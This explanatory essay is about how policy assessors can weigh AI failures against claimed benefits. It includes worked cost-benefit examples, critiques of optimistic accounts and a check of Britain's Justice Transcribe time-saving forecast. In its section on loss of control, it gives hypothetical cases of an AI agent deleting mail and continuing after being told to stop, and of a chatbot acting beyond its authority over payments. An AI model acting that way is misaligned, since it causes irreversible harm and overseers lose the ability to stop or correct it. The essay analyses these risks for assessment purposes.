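# Weighing the failures of advanced AI against its claimed benefits in policy assessment

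## What is being weighed: options, benefits and four kinds of failure

A policy assessment is a reasoned comparison of the effects of several courses of action, made to inform a public or company decision. The United States began to require such assessments for new regulations in 1978, calling them inflation impact assessments, and virtually every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, now uses them. Decisions about artificial intelligence call for the same kind of comparison, whether a welfare office is considering buying a tool that sorts applications, a company is considering releasing a model, or a legislature is considering a ban. In each case somebody claims a benefit, which here means a gain that is projected or asserted but not yet measured in use. The assessor then has to weigh that benefit against what happens when the system fails.

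### Options, baseline, period and people

An assessor has to compare specific options rather than judge AI in general, such as buying the tool, buying it and having staff check its decisions, hiring more staff, or carrying on as before. Australia's rules for regulatory analysis require at least three viable options. *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies from CDT, a digital-rights group in Washington, sensibly has the agency establish how severe its problem is and set measurable goals before it lists possible solutions, some of which should involve no AI and perhaps no technology at all. An agency that starts from a product tends not to list the alternatives.

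Assessors measure every option against a baseline, which is what would happen without the decision. The baseline can differ from present conditions, since a backlog may grow or staff may improve whether or not anyone buys software. American agencies have set baselines poorly. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, graded the baselines in 72 US regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010, and the average score was 2.4 out of 5. Four scored zero, and another 15 stated a baseline with no analysis or evidence behind it. Those grades are old and not specific to AI rules, but an assessor of AI can make the same mistake just as easily.

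Existing law complicates the choice of baseline. Suppose a regulator is writing detailed rules under an AI statute already in force. An assessor can compare the rules with a world without the statute and count all of the statute's costs and benefits, or compare them with a world that has the statute and count only the effects of the regulator's own choices. Either baseline is defensible, but measuring benefits against one and costs against the other makes the result meaningless.

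In a collection of views from Harvard Kennedy School, Jason Furman, an economist who advised the Obama administration, argues that policymakers should compare AI "with humans not the Almighty", because people also crash cars, hold biases and invent facts, in many cases more than machines do. He adds that delay does harm by postponing AI's benefits. Both points are sound, but they require work from AI's advocates as well as its critics. Someone has to measure how often humans err at the same task, and the harm from delay depends on how large the benefits turn out to be.

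Finally, an assessment has to state what period it covers and whose gains and losses it counts. A tool may cost money in its first year and save money in its third, while the harm may become apparent only after appeals are decided. A saving for the agency can also be a loss for the applicants, so a total for "society" means little unless the assessor says whom it includes.

### Four documents that carry the comparison

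A *regulatory impact analysis* tries to estimate a proposed rule's effects on everyone it touches. The American instructions for writing one are in Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB issued a revision in November 2023, then rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies must still quantify present and future benefits and costs as accurately as they can, a duty restated in *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011) from OIRA, the OMB office that reviews federal rules. But an executive order of January 2025 also requires them to repeal ten existing rules for each new one and to more than offset its cost. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test for new rules. If that reading is right, an agency issuing a rule against a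 dangerous use of AI would have to find savings elsewhere, however much harm the rule prevented.

An *impact assessment of one AI use* is narrower, covering a particular tool in a particular office. In the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, officials judge the likelihood and seriousness of harm in each risk category and record the controls and assumptions behind the judgement. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is for departments that develop, buy or use AI, and fits AI risk management into their existing risk process. Ratings for likelihood and consequence help officials see which risks need attention, but do not by themselves produce a sum of money to compare with the claimed savings.

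A *developer's risk report* concerns a model, often before anyone knows all the uses people will find for it. AI companies generally assess capabilities because certain capabilities are precursors of certain risks, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains. This is useful, but finding that a model could help with an attack does not establish how likely anyone is to suffer one. Companies also sort risks into tiers they define themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to work towards a common standard, found that the present approach makes it hard to see the overall risk or each developer's share of it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is more critical, arguing that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions,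 and frequently make no serious attempt to cover the pathways by which a system could do harm. It proposes adapting techniques from the nuclear and aerospace industries.

A *scientific assessment for governments* reviews what researchers know and leaves the choice of policy to others. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Think tanks write shorter documents for a similar audience, but they do recommend policies. One example is the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. It argues that, in practice, the thing to analyse is often the model together with the staff, procedures and data around it. This is why none of the four documents can replace another. For example, a developer can test the model thoroughly and still know little about how a housing office will use it.

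### Error, distribution shift, opacity and loss of control

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail to do what people rely on it to do. The four that matter most here exclude deliberate misuse, in which the system does exactly what its user wants and the harm comes from the user's aim.

**Error** is a wrong output under the conditions for which the developers built and tested the system. An example is a school district's chatbot giving a parent the wrong enrolment deadline in answer to a routine question. In the Harvard Kennedy School collection, Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, explains that such answers arise because language models predict the next word, and a likely word may not be a true one. Error is the easiest of the four failures to assess, because an assessor can run the system on a few thousand cases with known answers, count the mistakes, and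 do the same for the people who now do the job.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases on which developers trained and tested a system and the cases it handles in use. For example, a driver-assistance camera trained on dry roads may be used in snow. Fagan's warning about bias describes another form, in which the training data do not represent the population the system serves. Testing on more of the same data cannot reveal the problem, because those data do not include the new conditions. The failure appears when conditions change, which may be months after the assessor has signed off on a low error rate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that performance is uneven across tasks and that there is often a gap between test results and reliability in the field.

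**Opacity** is the inability of users, overseers or developers to establish why a system produced an output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application and neither the clerk nor the firm that sold the model can find out why, the applicant has a grievance even if the rejection was right. For an assessor, the larger problem is that opacity hides other failures. A system may reach correct answers by relying on an accidental regularity in its data. It then makes few errors, and nobody can see that it will fail once the regularity disappears.

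**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and people cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, an AI agent asked to tidy a mailbox might start deleting correspondence and carry on despite instructions to stop. More serious cases involve systems with access to money, networks or infrastructure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among its systemic risks, alongside risks such as cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Assessors have few past cases to work from, so counting them gives at best a rough guide to future ones. Some outcomes may also be irreversible, in which case the usual method of learning from a failure and correcting it would not work.

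The four kinds of failure overlap in practice. A single wrongful refusal may be an error, result from a shift, and be impossible to explain. Separating them is still useful because each kind requires different evidence, and a good result on one is not evidence about the others.

### The basic sum

The simplest way to put benefits and failures on one scale is expected value: take all possible outcomes, multiply each by its probability, and add up the results. For an AI system this gives

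Net benefit = *B* − (*p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ + …) − *S*

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of each failure over the stated period, *C* its cost if it happens, and *S* the cost of safeguards. For failures that recur, such as errors, *p* becomes the expected number of them. Everything is a difference from the baseline, so mistakes that the existing staff would have made anyway drop out.

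The formula can be applied to an example Fagan uses in teaching, a hypothetical chatbot that decides from people's finances whether they qualify for housing assistance (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Lecturer Mark Fagan on Identifying AI Risks for Organizations*, 2026). The figures below are invented and do not come from his lecture. Suppose the chatbot would save an agency $800,000 a year after purchase and running costs, but would wrongly refuse 200 more applicants than caseworkers do, at a cost of $1,500 each. Suppose each year also brings a 1 in 10 chance that a change in rents or rules makes a batch of decisions wrong, costing $1 million; a 1 in 20 chance that an appeal body makes the agency redo decisions nobody can explain, also costing $1 million; and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chatbot, which can reach the payment system, acts beyond its authority before staff can stop it, costing $20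 million. Basic safeguards cost $150,000.

| Thousands of dollars a year, against the baseline | Chatbot | Chatbot, with staff checking refusals | Simpler form and more caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit after purchase and running costs | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| Errors | −300 | −150 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| Opacity | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Loss of control | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Safeguards | −150 | −250 | 0 |
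| **Net benefit** | **180** | **230** | **200** |

Without extra checking, the chatbot is better than doing nothing but worse than an improved form. Spending $100,000 on extra checking halves the wrongful refusals and makes the chatbot better than both. A safeguard pays for itself whenever it cuts the expected cost of failure by more than its price, so an assessor should treat the same system with different safeguards as separate options.

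The failures can be added up this way even when one makes another more likely, as long as the probabilities account for this. The method goes wrong when failures that occur together do more harm than they would separately. For example, opacity can worsen the harm from distribution shift, because if nobody can see why decisions have changed, bad decisions accumulate for longer before anyone stops them.

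The sum also leaves three questions open, one of which is who bears the harm. In the example, the agency keeps the savings while 200 households bear the harm from the errors, and the total would be the same if those households were rich. An average of $1,500 may also hide much worse cases. In the Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers*, practitioners and researchers say that a wrongful denial can be a matter of life and death for someone who depends on a public programme.

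The formula also leaves out irreversibility. If two losses have the same price, it treats them as equal, even if the agency can repair one next year and nobody can ever repair the other. An assessor can add something for the choices that a permanent loss closes off, but the formula does not require this.

The assessment also depends on the probabilities. If the chance of losing control were one in a hundred rather than one in a thousand, the chatbot's net benefit without the extra checks would fall from $180,000 to nothing. It would take a long time to learn from experience which figure is right, since the probability of two years without incident is about 98 per cent under the higher figure and 99.8 per cent under the lower. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where the bad outcomes can be named but there is no basis for assigning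 them probabilities. Much of the argument over advanced AI concerns uncertainty in Knight's sense, for which there are decision rules other than expected value.

### From a list of risks to the cost-benefit analysis

Fagan, Gong and Ulmer (2026), in *AI for the People*, offer a four-step framework that starts with listing the risks and ends with including them in the cost-benefit analysis. They call this deliberate, analytical and research-based approach "thinking slow". They defend it partly by arguing that people will adopt more applications of AI only if the early ones succeed, which is a reason an AI enthusiast could accept.

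The framework is useful because it includes risk in the calculation. Otherwise, a department can easily write a careful risk register and a confident business case, file them separately, and base its decision on the business case. To include the listed risks in the calculation, officials need at least a likelihood and a consequence for each one, which the Australian guidance has them record, and then need to put a price on each risk.

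Listing the risks comes first because any risk left off the list is counted as zero. Fagan's short list for governments, in the Harvard Kennedy School collection, covers data privacy, false outputs, bias and disinformation. False outputs are errors, and bias from unrepresentative data is a kind of distribution shift. The list omits opacity and loss of control, which may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about school enrolment. But an agency that used the same list for a system with access to its payment accounts would leave its largest possible loss out of the assessment.

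## Finding what a favourable account leaves out

Officials often learn about a technology from people who are keen on it, so a failure can drop out of an assessment long before anyone lists the risks. Critics of the AI industry allege that favourable accounts omit the failures. Anyone can test this allegation on a particular document by checking whether the author mentions each of the four failures, estimates its cost, or gives a reason for setting it aside. A stated reason is useful because an assessor can check it.

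The three accounts below come from the head of an AI company, an investor and a government. None is a policy assessment, so none needed to list every cost. The problem arises when someone copies a benefit from one of them into a business case without its conditions.

### Three optimistic accounts

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His central prediction is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these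 discoveries, which suggests to him that a shortage of talent limits how many are made. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent, but not a hundred times, because experiments take time and some depend on the results of others.

Amodei calls all this guesswork and says he is describing a world in which "everything goes right". In a parenthesis on loss of control, he says that an aligned AI, one whose aims match those of the people it serves, would not want to harm anyone, and that an unaligned one belongs in a discussion of risks. On opacity, he hopes researchers will learn to look inside a model for hidden biases before courts rely on it. He agrees that worries about AI discriminating in court are important, but says almost nothing else about wrong outputs or unfamiliar conditions. It would be unfair to accuse him of hiding the dangers. He explains that his company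 usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes Amodei's follow-up essay as being about the dangers.

His predictions are still conditional, so an assessor who uses them has to multiply the predicted benefit by the probability that the condition holds. Suppose "everything goes right" means that five independent things all happen, each with a 90 per cent chance. The chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the benefit depends on all five, its expected value is about three-fifths of the headline figure, before the assessor subtracts any losses from the other 41 per cent of cases.

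*Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, is much less guarded. He predicts a tireless AI tutor for every child, faster growth and fewer deaths in war. He then considers five feared harms and rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, but answers that most such acts are already illegal and that defenders can use AI too. He thinks the greatest risk is that China achieves dominance in AI and the West does not.

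Of the four failures, Andreessen discusses only loss of control as a failure of AI, and he gives three reasons for dismissing it. First, he calls the fear of a murderous AI a "category error", since software is not alive and has no goals. But loss of control, as defined here, requires neither life nor malice. The mailbox agent that carries on after its owner tells it to stop is out of control whether or not it has goals. Second, he objects that the fear cannot be tested. Asking for a test is reasonable, and testers can partly provide one by giving a system limited permissions and counting how often it exceeds them. The same demand applies to his prediction that AI tutors will be infinitely patient and knowledgeable, for which he offers no test. Third, he says that some of the people who warn about AI are paid to do so or belong to something like a cult. This has no bearing on whether they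 are right, and his own firm invests in AI companies.

Andreessen's essay treats error as a human weakness. He writes that commanders make terrible decisions in war and that AI advisers would help them make fewer. He may be right about the commanders, but he does not consider how often the advisers would be wrong. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed a related inconsistency. Andreessen describes AI as compassionate when discussing its benefits but as only code when discussing its risks.

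*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the White House, identifies slow adoption as the main obstacle to the benefits of AI, particularly in large organisations and in sectors such as health care. It attributes this to distrust, poor understanding, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk, and proposes a "try-first" culture. It also has sections on research into interpretability, control and robustness, on evaluating AI systems, and on responding to incidents. The plan therefore covers three of the four failures, at least by name, since interpretability relates to opacity, control relates to loss of control, and robustness relates to distribution shift.

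Readers disagree about how much that coverage is worth. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers a call for major investment in interpretability, control and robustness central to the plan. A July 2025 commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, lists interpretability among the issues that the plan overlooks and that may need more federal involvement. Even if a research programme is a serious response to a problem, it may give an agency buying software this year no idea what the problem will cost. The White House argues for faster adoption without quantifying either the failures or the gains. To its credit, the plan proposes measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks and setting up test sites whose users would have to share their results.

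| | Amodei | Andreessen | White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A sentence on discrimination in courts | Only as a human failing that AI would reduce | Absent from the case for adoption |
| Distribution shift | Absent | Absent | Research on robustness |
| Opacity | Hope that researchers can inspect models | Absent | Research on interpretability |
| Loss of control | Set aside by assumption | Rejected, with reasons | Research on control |
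| Price of any failure | None | None | None in the case for adoption |

The allegation is therefore only partly right. All three accounts mention loss of control, the most dramatic failure, but they give ordinary error the least attention. An assessor who relied on them would learn that AI might one day escape human control, but not how often it gets routine cases wrong.

### The assumption that the system works

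Three documents are too few to show how common the omission is. Larger samples have been studied, but they cover related kinds of writing. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its possible negative effects. The papers date from 2019 or earlier, before one of the conferences began asking authors for a statement of wider impact, so the share discussing negative effects may since have risen. Technical papers are also a poor guide to what governments publish.

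Cautious accounts of AI can leave out its errors too. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of AI ethics guidelines written by people worried about AI. Few of the guidelines acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised, and only one explicitly proposed ensuring that it meets the public's expectations.

Raji and colleagues mainly argue that critics of AI often share its promoters' assumption that the systems work. Audits of hiring software, for example, concentrate on the "four-fifths rule", an American rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The auditors rarely mention whether the software can identify good workers. A program that picked applicants at random would generally pass such an audit. The paper notes exceptions, including American guidance on AI in medical devices, which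 strongly emphasises performance.

To show that the assumption is often false, the researchers started with a database of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled with journalists' help. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the causes into four classes.

*Impossible tasks* are those that no system could perform. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict criminality from a photograph of a face, although nothing in a face could reveal it. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this group, because police records show where people report crimes and where officers look for them, not necessarily where crimes occur.

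*Engineering failures* come from choices made during development. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests that foreign students took for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office began cancelling visas although it lacked the expertise to validate the results. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, the company wrongly invalidated between about 340 and 10,000 tests. Of the 12,500 people who appealed, 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them did so by disproving the allegation, so the appeals do not establish the true error rate.

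*Failures after deployment* occur when a system encounters conditions or users that its developers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly raised the chance of false matches. When asked what to do during a seizure, Google's search engine answered with a list of things not to do, because its underlying language model had missed the negation.

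*Communication failures* occur when a seller misdescribes what a product can do. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, tested Amazon's facial recognition software on members of Congress at the default setting, and the software falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95 or 99 per cent, but its own marketing had used 80 or 85 per cent. At least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

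Engineering failures and failures after deployment largely correspond to error and distribution shift. Impossible tasks and false claims instead affect the benefit *B* in the basic sum. If the software cannot do the job at all, *B* is zero or negative and no safeguard can make it worth buying. Raji and colleagues conclude that there is no need to weigh the pros and cons of a product that does not work. This is true of the Harrisburg software, but most products work to some degree, and the assessor still has to find out how well.

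The cases show how systems fail but not how often, because journalists report disasters and nobody adds a system to a database of controversies for working well. Raji and colleagues also dismiss worries about losing control of AI as extremely premature, on the grounds that a system has to work before it can work too well. That judgement dates from 2022, and its reasoning is weak. An AI agent can be good at its task but bad at staying within its permissions, in which case losing control of it is another way the system fails to work.

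Later work has developed the idea of impossible tasks more than the count of cases. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) traces American policy on three examples: software that infers emotion or personality, predictive policing, and software that infers gender or sexuality. Sharma found no major federal policy that addressed any of them. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exemptions for investigating crime. Wang and colleagues, whom Sharma cites, go further and argue that systems that predict people's futures to make decisions about them should be presumed illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

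Calling something impossible also requires evidence. Sharma concedes that the classifications are contentious. A Brookings Institution report argued for keeping emotion recognition out of federal law enforcement but against an outright ban, because the technology might yet make valuable contributions. Without resolving that dispute, a buyer can ask the vendor for results on cases like its own and decline to buy if there are none.

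### How liking a technology affects judgements of risk

An honest writer can still produce a lopsided account. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that people often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it, which they called the affect heuristic. People who like the technology rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, and those who dislike it do the reverse. But there is no general reason to expect a beneficial technology to be safe. If anything, technologies that remain in use despite serious dangers are likely to be those with large benefits.

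Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) tested the idea in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies, some of them under time pressure. Those under time pressure tended more strongly to pair high benefit with low risk, as one would expect if people rely on feeling when they have no time to think. In another experiment, students read short passages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each passage described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. Students who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimates of the risks, even though the passage didn't mention risks. Information about risks likewise changed their estimates of the benefits.

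If officials react in the same way, a persuasive case for AI's benefits will make its risks look smaller, even if it never mentions them. Andreessen's essay fits the pattern, although one essay is not enough to diagnose a bias. Amodei's does not, because he believes most people underestimate both the benefits of AI and its risks.

Surveys about AI are consistent with the heuristic but do not prove it. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56 per cent of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Only 15 per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 per cent of the public. The experts may discount AI's dangers because they like it, or because many of them make their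 living from it, or they may know more than the public does. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so an assessor should not treat either group's attitude as a measure of AI's benefits or dangers.

A simple precaution is to have one person estimate the failures before seeing the benefits case, while somebody else estimates the benefits. This stops one set of numbers from influencing the other, though it does not remove anyone's feelings about AI.

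### What cautious accounts leave out

People who dislike a technology make the opposite mistake. They describe a machine's failures and omit those of people doing the same job. The paper by Raji and colleagues opens with MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One claimant, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. This is strong evidence that the state used a bad system, but an assessor also needs to know how many more people MIDAS wrongly accused than human investigators would have.

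The objection to predictive policing has a similar gap. If crime records are too distorted for software to predict where crimes will happen, they are also too distorted for a police commander to plan patrols from. The software may still be worse, for instance because officers trust it more than they would trust a colleague, but a critic has to show this.

The omission is serious in some fields because the human record there is poor. Amodei points out that legal systems depend on vague standards, which judges often apply with bias, and that many people never receive public services they are entitled to. An AI system that made mistakes in both areas could still improve on the present, but it could also make things worse, and he offers no measurements either way.

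Caution also does harm when it postpones a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei argues that they could have done so in about two. The seven-month difference harmed people who would have been vaccinated earlier. The argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much the longer checks helped in finding side effects and in giving people a reason to accept the vaccine.

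Advocates can exaggerate the cost of delay, just as critics can ignore it. The housing chatbot from the previous section, with staff checking its refusals, has a net benefit of $230,000 a year. The agency loses that amount if it postpones the chatbot for a year and does nothing else. If it uses the simpler form and extra caseworkers that year, it gains $200,000, so the delay costs only $30,000. A vendor who quoted the gross benefit of $800,000 as the cost of delay would then overstate it by a factor of more than 26. With the form and caseworkers in place, the delay is worthwhile if a year of testing prevents more than $30,000 of expected harm.

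### Lists of benefits and risks

Some public bodies try to avoid both omissions by listing gains and dangers together. *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (OECD, 2024) lists ten benefits and ten risks selected by an expert group. The benefits include faster scientific progress, higher productivity, and better health care and education. The risks include incidents in critical systems, AI whose objectives do not match human values, and systems that nobody can explain well enough to hold anyone accountable. These risks roughly cover error, loss of control and opacity, so the list is a better starting point than any of the three optimistic accounts.

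The list of ten benefits and ten risks still doesn't show which outcomes are likelier or how large they would be. It includes less inequality and poverty among the benefits and more of both among the risks. Either could happen, depending on who uses AI, for what, and under which policies. The equal number of benefits and risks also doesn't show that they balance, since ten small benefits would not make up for one catastrophe, and ten small risks would not outweigh a cure for cancer.

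The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by contrast, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage them. It classes both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, so it includes mundane failures as well as dramatic ones. Benefits are not among its subjects, and an assessor who used it alone would have a well-researched account of only one side.

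The housing chatbot scored better than doing nothing once each benefit and failure had a probability and a price, although a count of one benefit against four kinds of failure would favour rejecting it. With other figures, the same list would support the opposite decision.

### A checklist for reading any account

1. Write down each claimed benefit together with its conditions. If the author assumes that AI works as intended, estimate how likely that is.
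2. Look for evidence that the system can do this particular task, on cases like the ones it will handle, from someone other than the seller.
3. Search for error, distribution shift, opacity and loss of control separately. For each, note whether the author mentions it, prices it, or gives a reason for setting it aside.
4. Test the reasons. An argument about an opponent's motives is not evidence about a system.
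5. Find the human error rate for the same task. If the author gives only the machine's failures or only the people's, the comparison is incomplete.
6. Compare any cost of delay with the best option available in the meantime.
7. Ask what would change the author's mind about the benefits, and then ask the same about the risks.

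## Checking the benefit figures

In the basic sum, the benefit *B* is a single number, and assessors usually receive it that way, in hours or pounds. It depends on four claims: the system can do the task, the workers who use it save time, their organisation then produces more or better output, and somebody is better off as a result. Each claim can be false even when the one before it is true. A program may draft good letters that staff rewrite anyway. Staff may save an hour a day on drafting while the letters still wait just as long for a manager's signature. The office may send twice as many letters, but the recipients may not need any of them.

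### Britain's 450,000 hours

Justice Transcribe records meetings between probation officers in England and Wales and the people they supervise, then produces a transcript and a summary for the file. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service piloted it in 2025 and gave it to all officers in February and March 2026. They estimate that it will save around 450,000 hours a year. *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, an October 2026 press release from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports this figure as the ministry and service's estimate, not the auditors' own. The accompanying case study, the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, gives managers a practical example to learn from.

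The Ministry of Justice had explained the figure in June, in *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), as a forecast that combines assumptions about how widely officers use the tool, how many minutes they save per meeting and how many meetings they hold in a year. The ministry warns that the forecast is "not a measure of observed time saved". Elsewhere in the release, it uses a saving of about ten minutes per meeting, which the probation service's workforce team supplied as a "broad operational assumption". If the forecast also uses ten minutes, 450,000 hours implies 2.7 million meetings a year.

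An assessor can check that volume against actual use. Officers had summarised over 800,000 meetings by 2 June 2026. The Ministry of Justice reported over 1.2 million by 29 July, and its *AI Action Plan Explorer* gives over 1.5 million by 14 September. The increase from June to September is roughly 700,000 meetings in 104 days, or about 2.5 million a year. At ten minutes saved per meeting, that rate would save some 410,000 hours a year. The forecast of use therefore looks reasonable.

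The ten-minute figure is much weaker. Each minute saved adds 45,000 hours a year to the total, so if officers actually save six minutes, the total falls to 270,000 hours. When the Ministry of Justice first published the calculation in February, it called the result illustrative because the calculation ignores differences in the length and type of meeting, how officers use the tool and the quality of the summaries.

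The pilots do not show whether the assumed ten-minute saving is right. One Ministry of Justice page reports that the tool cut note-taking time by 75 per cent, while the ministry's *AI in Action* gives 50 per cent. Ten minutes is 75 per cent of about 13 minutes and 50 per cent of 20, so either figure could be consistent with the assumption, but neither page gives the time officers used to spend on their notes. In *Probation*, a written answer to Parliament on the ministry's behalf, Richards (2025) called the early evaluations positive but included no figures.

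People often dropped the estimate's qualifications when they repeated it. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* notes that the ministry told Parliament that 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, and later reported that the tool "has saved" more than 160,000 hours. Both totals are based on the assumed saving of ten minutes per meeting. The Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a press release from June, divided the annual forecast of 450,000 hours by 24 to get 18,750 calendar days. Officers don't work 24-hour days, so dividing the hours among the roughly 12,000 officers who have the tool is more informative. Each would save about 37.5 hours a year, or 43 minutes a week.

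Officers gave the tool an average of 4.7 stars out of 5 in more than 63,000 reviews, although the ministry cautions that the reviews were voluntary and may not represent all users. They are good evidence that many officers find the tool helpful, but they do little to show that it saves them ten minutes.

### Errors in the notes

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body concerned with the social effects of AI, published a study of similar tools in social work in February 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that social workers welcomed the tools and many said they saved time. But the study also found that the tools introduced bias and "hallucinations" (plausible statements with no basis in what anyone said). Councils were not fully assessing these risks, and their evaluations focused on efficiency rather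 than on the people receiving care.

In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Institute's Imogen Parker (2026) accepts that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, and does not conclude that councils should abandon them. She warns, however, that notes nobody has reviewed properly could have serious consequences. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* describes many parallels with probation. It highlights the finding that social workers take full responsibility for the notes but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Social workers who think a tool is very reliable are likely to check its notes less than their colleagues do.

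Some errors would survive even a careful check. The London School of Economics' *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes an experiment in which its researchers had AI models summarise real case notes, changing only the person's gender. Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's, and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often in the summaries about men. A social worker who reads one summary at a time may find every sentence accurate and still not notice that the summary understates the person's needs, because the bias is visible only when somebody compares many pairs. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the same difference, so a buyer has good reason to run such a test before choosing a model.

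This indicates that the ministry should measure how often Justice Transcribe's summaries omit or invent important details, though it doesn't establish the error rate. If a summary omits a threat against a former partner, an officer who relies on it months later may underestimate the danger. If it includes a threat nobody made, the person under supervision may face stricter conditions.

### What remains after checking

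Checking prevents some of this harm but takes time. In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, computing lecturer Thorne describes how West Midlands Police used output from Microsoft Copilot that referred to disorder at a nonexistent football match. Thorne points out that if someone has to verify every significant claim, this reduces the saving.

The effect on Justice Transcribe's forecast can be large. Suppose officers spend a quarter of the saved time checking the notes, and half of the rest becomes useful work. Suppose also that an hour of an officer's time is worth £25 and the tool costs £3 million a year to run. All four figures are invented.

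| | Hours a year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast saving | 450,000 | £11.25 million |
| After checking takes a quarter | 337,500 | £8.44 million |
| After half the remainder becomes useful work | 168,750 | £4.22 million |
| After running costs | | £1.22 million |

Without the two deductions, the net benefit would have been £8.25 million. The deductions reduce the hours by 62.5 per cent but the net benefit by 85 per cent, because the running costs stay the same. Deducting the checking could also count it twice, because the ministry does not specify whether its ten minutes already allows for it. If it does, 225,000 hours would become useful work.

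Saved time may still have value when it isn't spent on more work. An officer in the pilot described having ten appointments in a day and leaving at 8pm with all the notes finished for the first time. If the tool lets that officer go home earlier, the officer benefits even though the service doesn't supervise anyone more closely. The assessor should count this as better working conditions, not as extra hours of supervision.

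The cost of errors that officers miss must also be subtracted from the benefit. If one note in a thousand contained a harmful mistake that the officer missed, 2.7 million meetings would produce 2,700 such notes a year. An average cost of about £450 per mistake would then cancel out the £1.22 million. This is a break-even value, the value an uncertain quantity must have for benefits to equal costs. Whether £450 is too high or too low depends on how one prices wrong decisions about people, which the next section discusses.

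### Developers who work faster, or think they do

Software companies record much of what their developers do, so researchers can test the middle of the chain there. The best-known warning comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 246 real tasks to 16 developers who knew their projects well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

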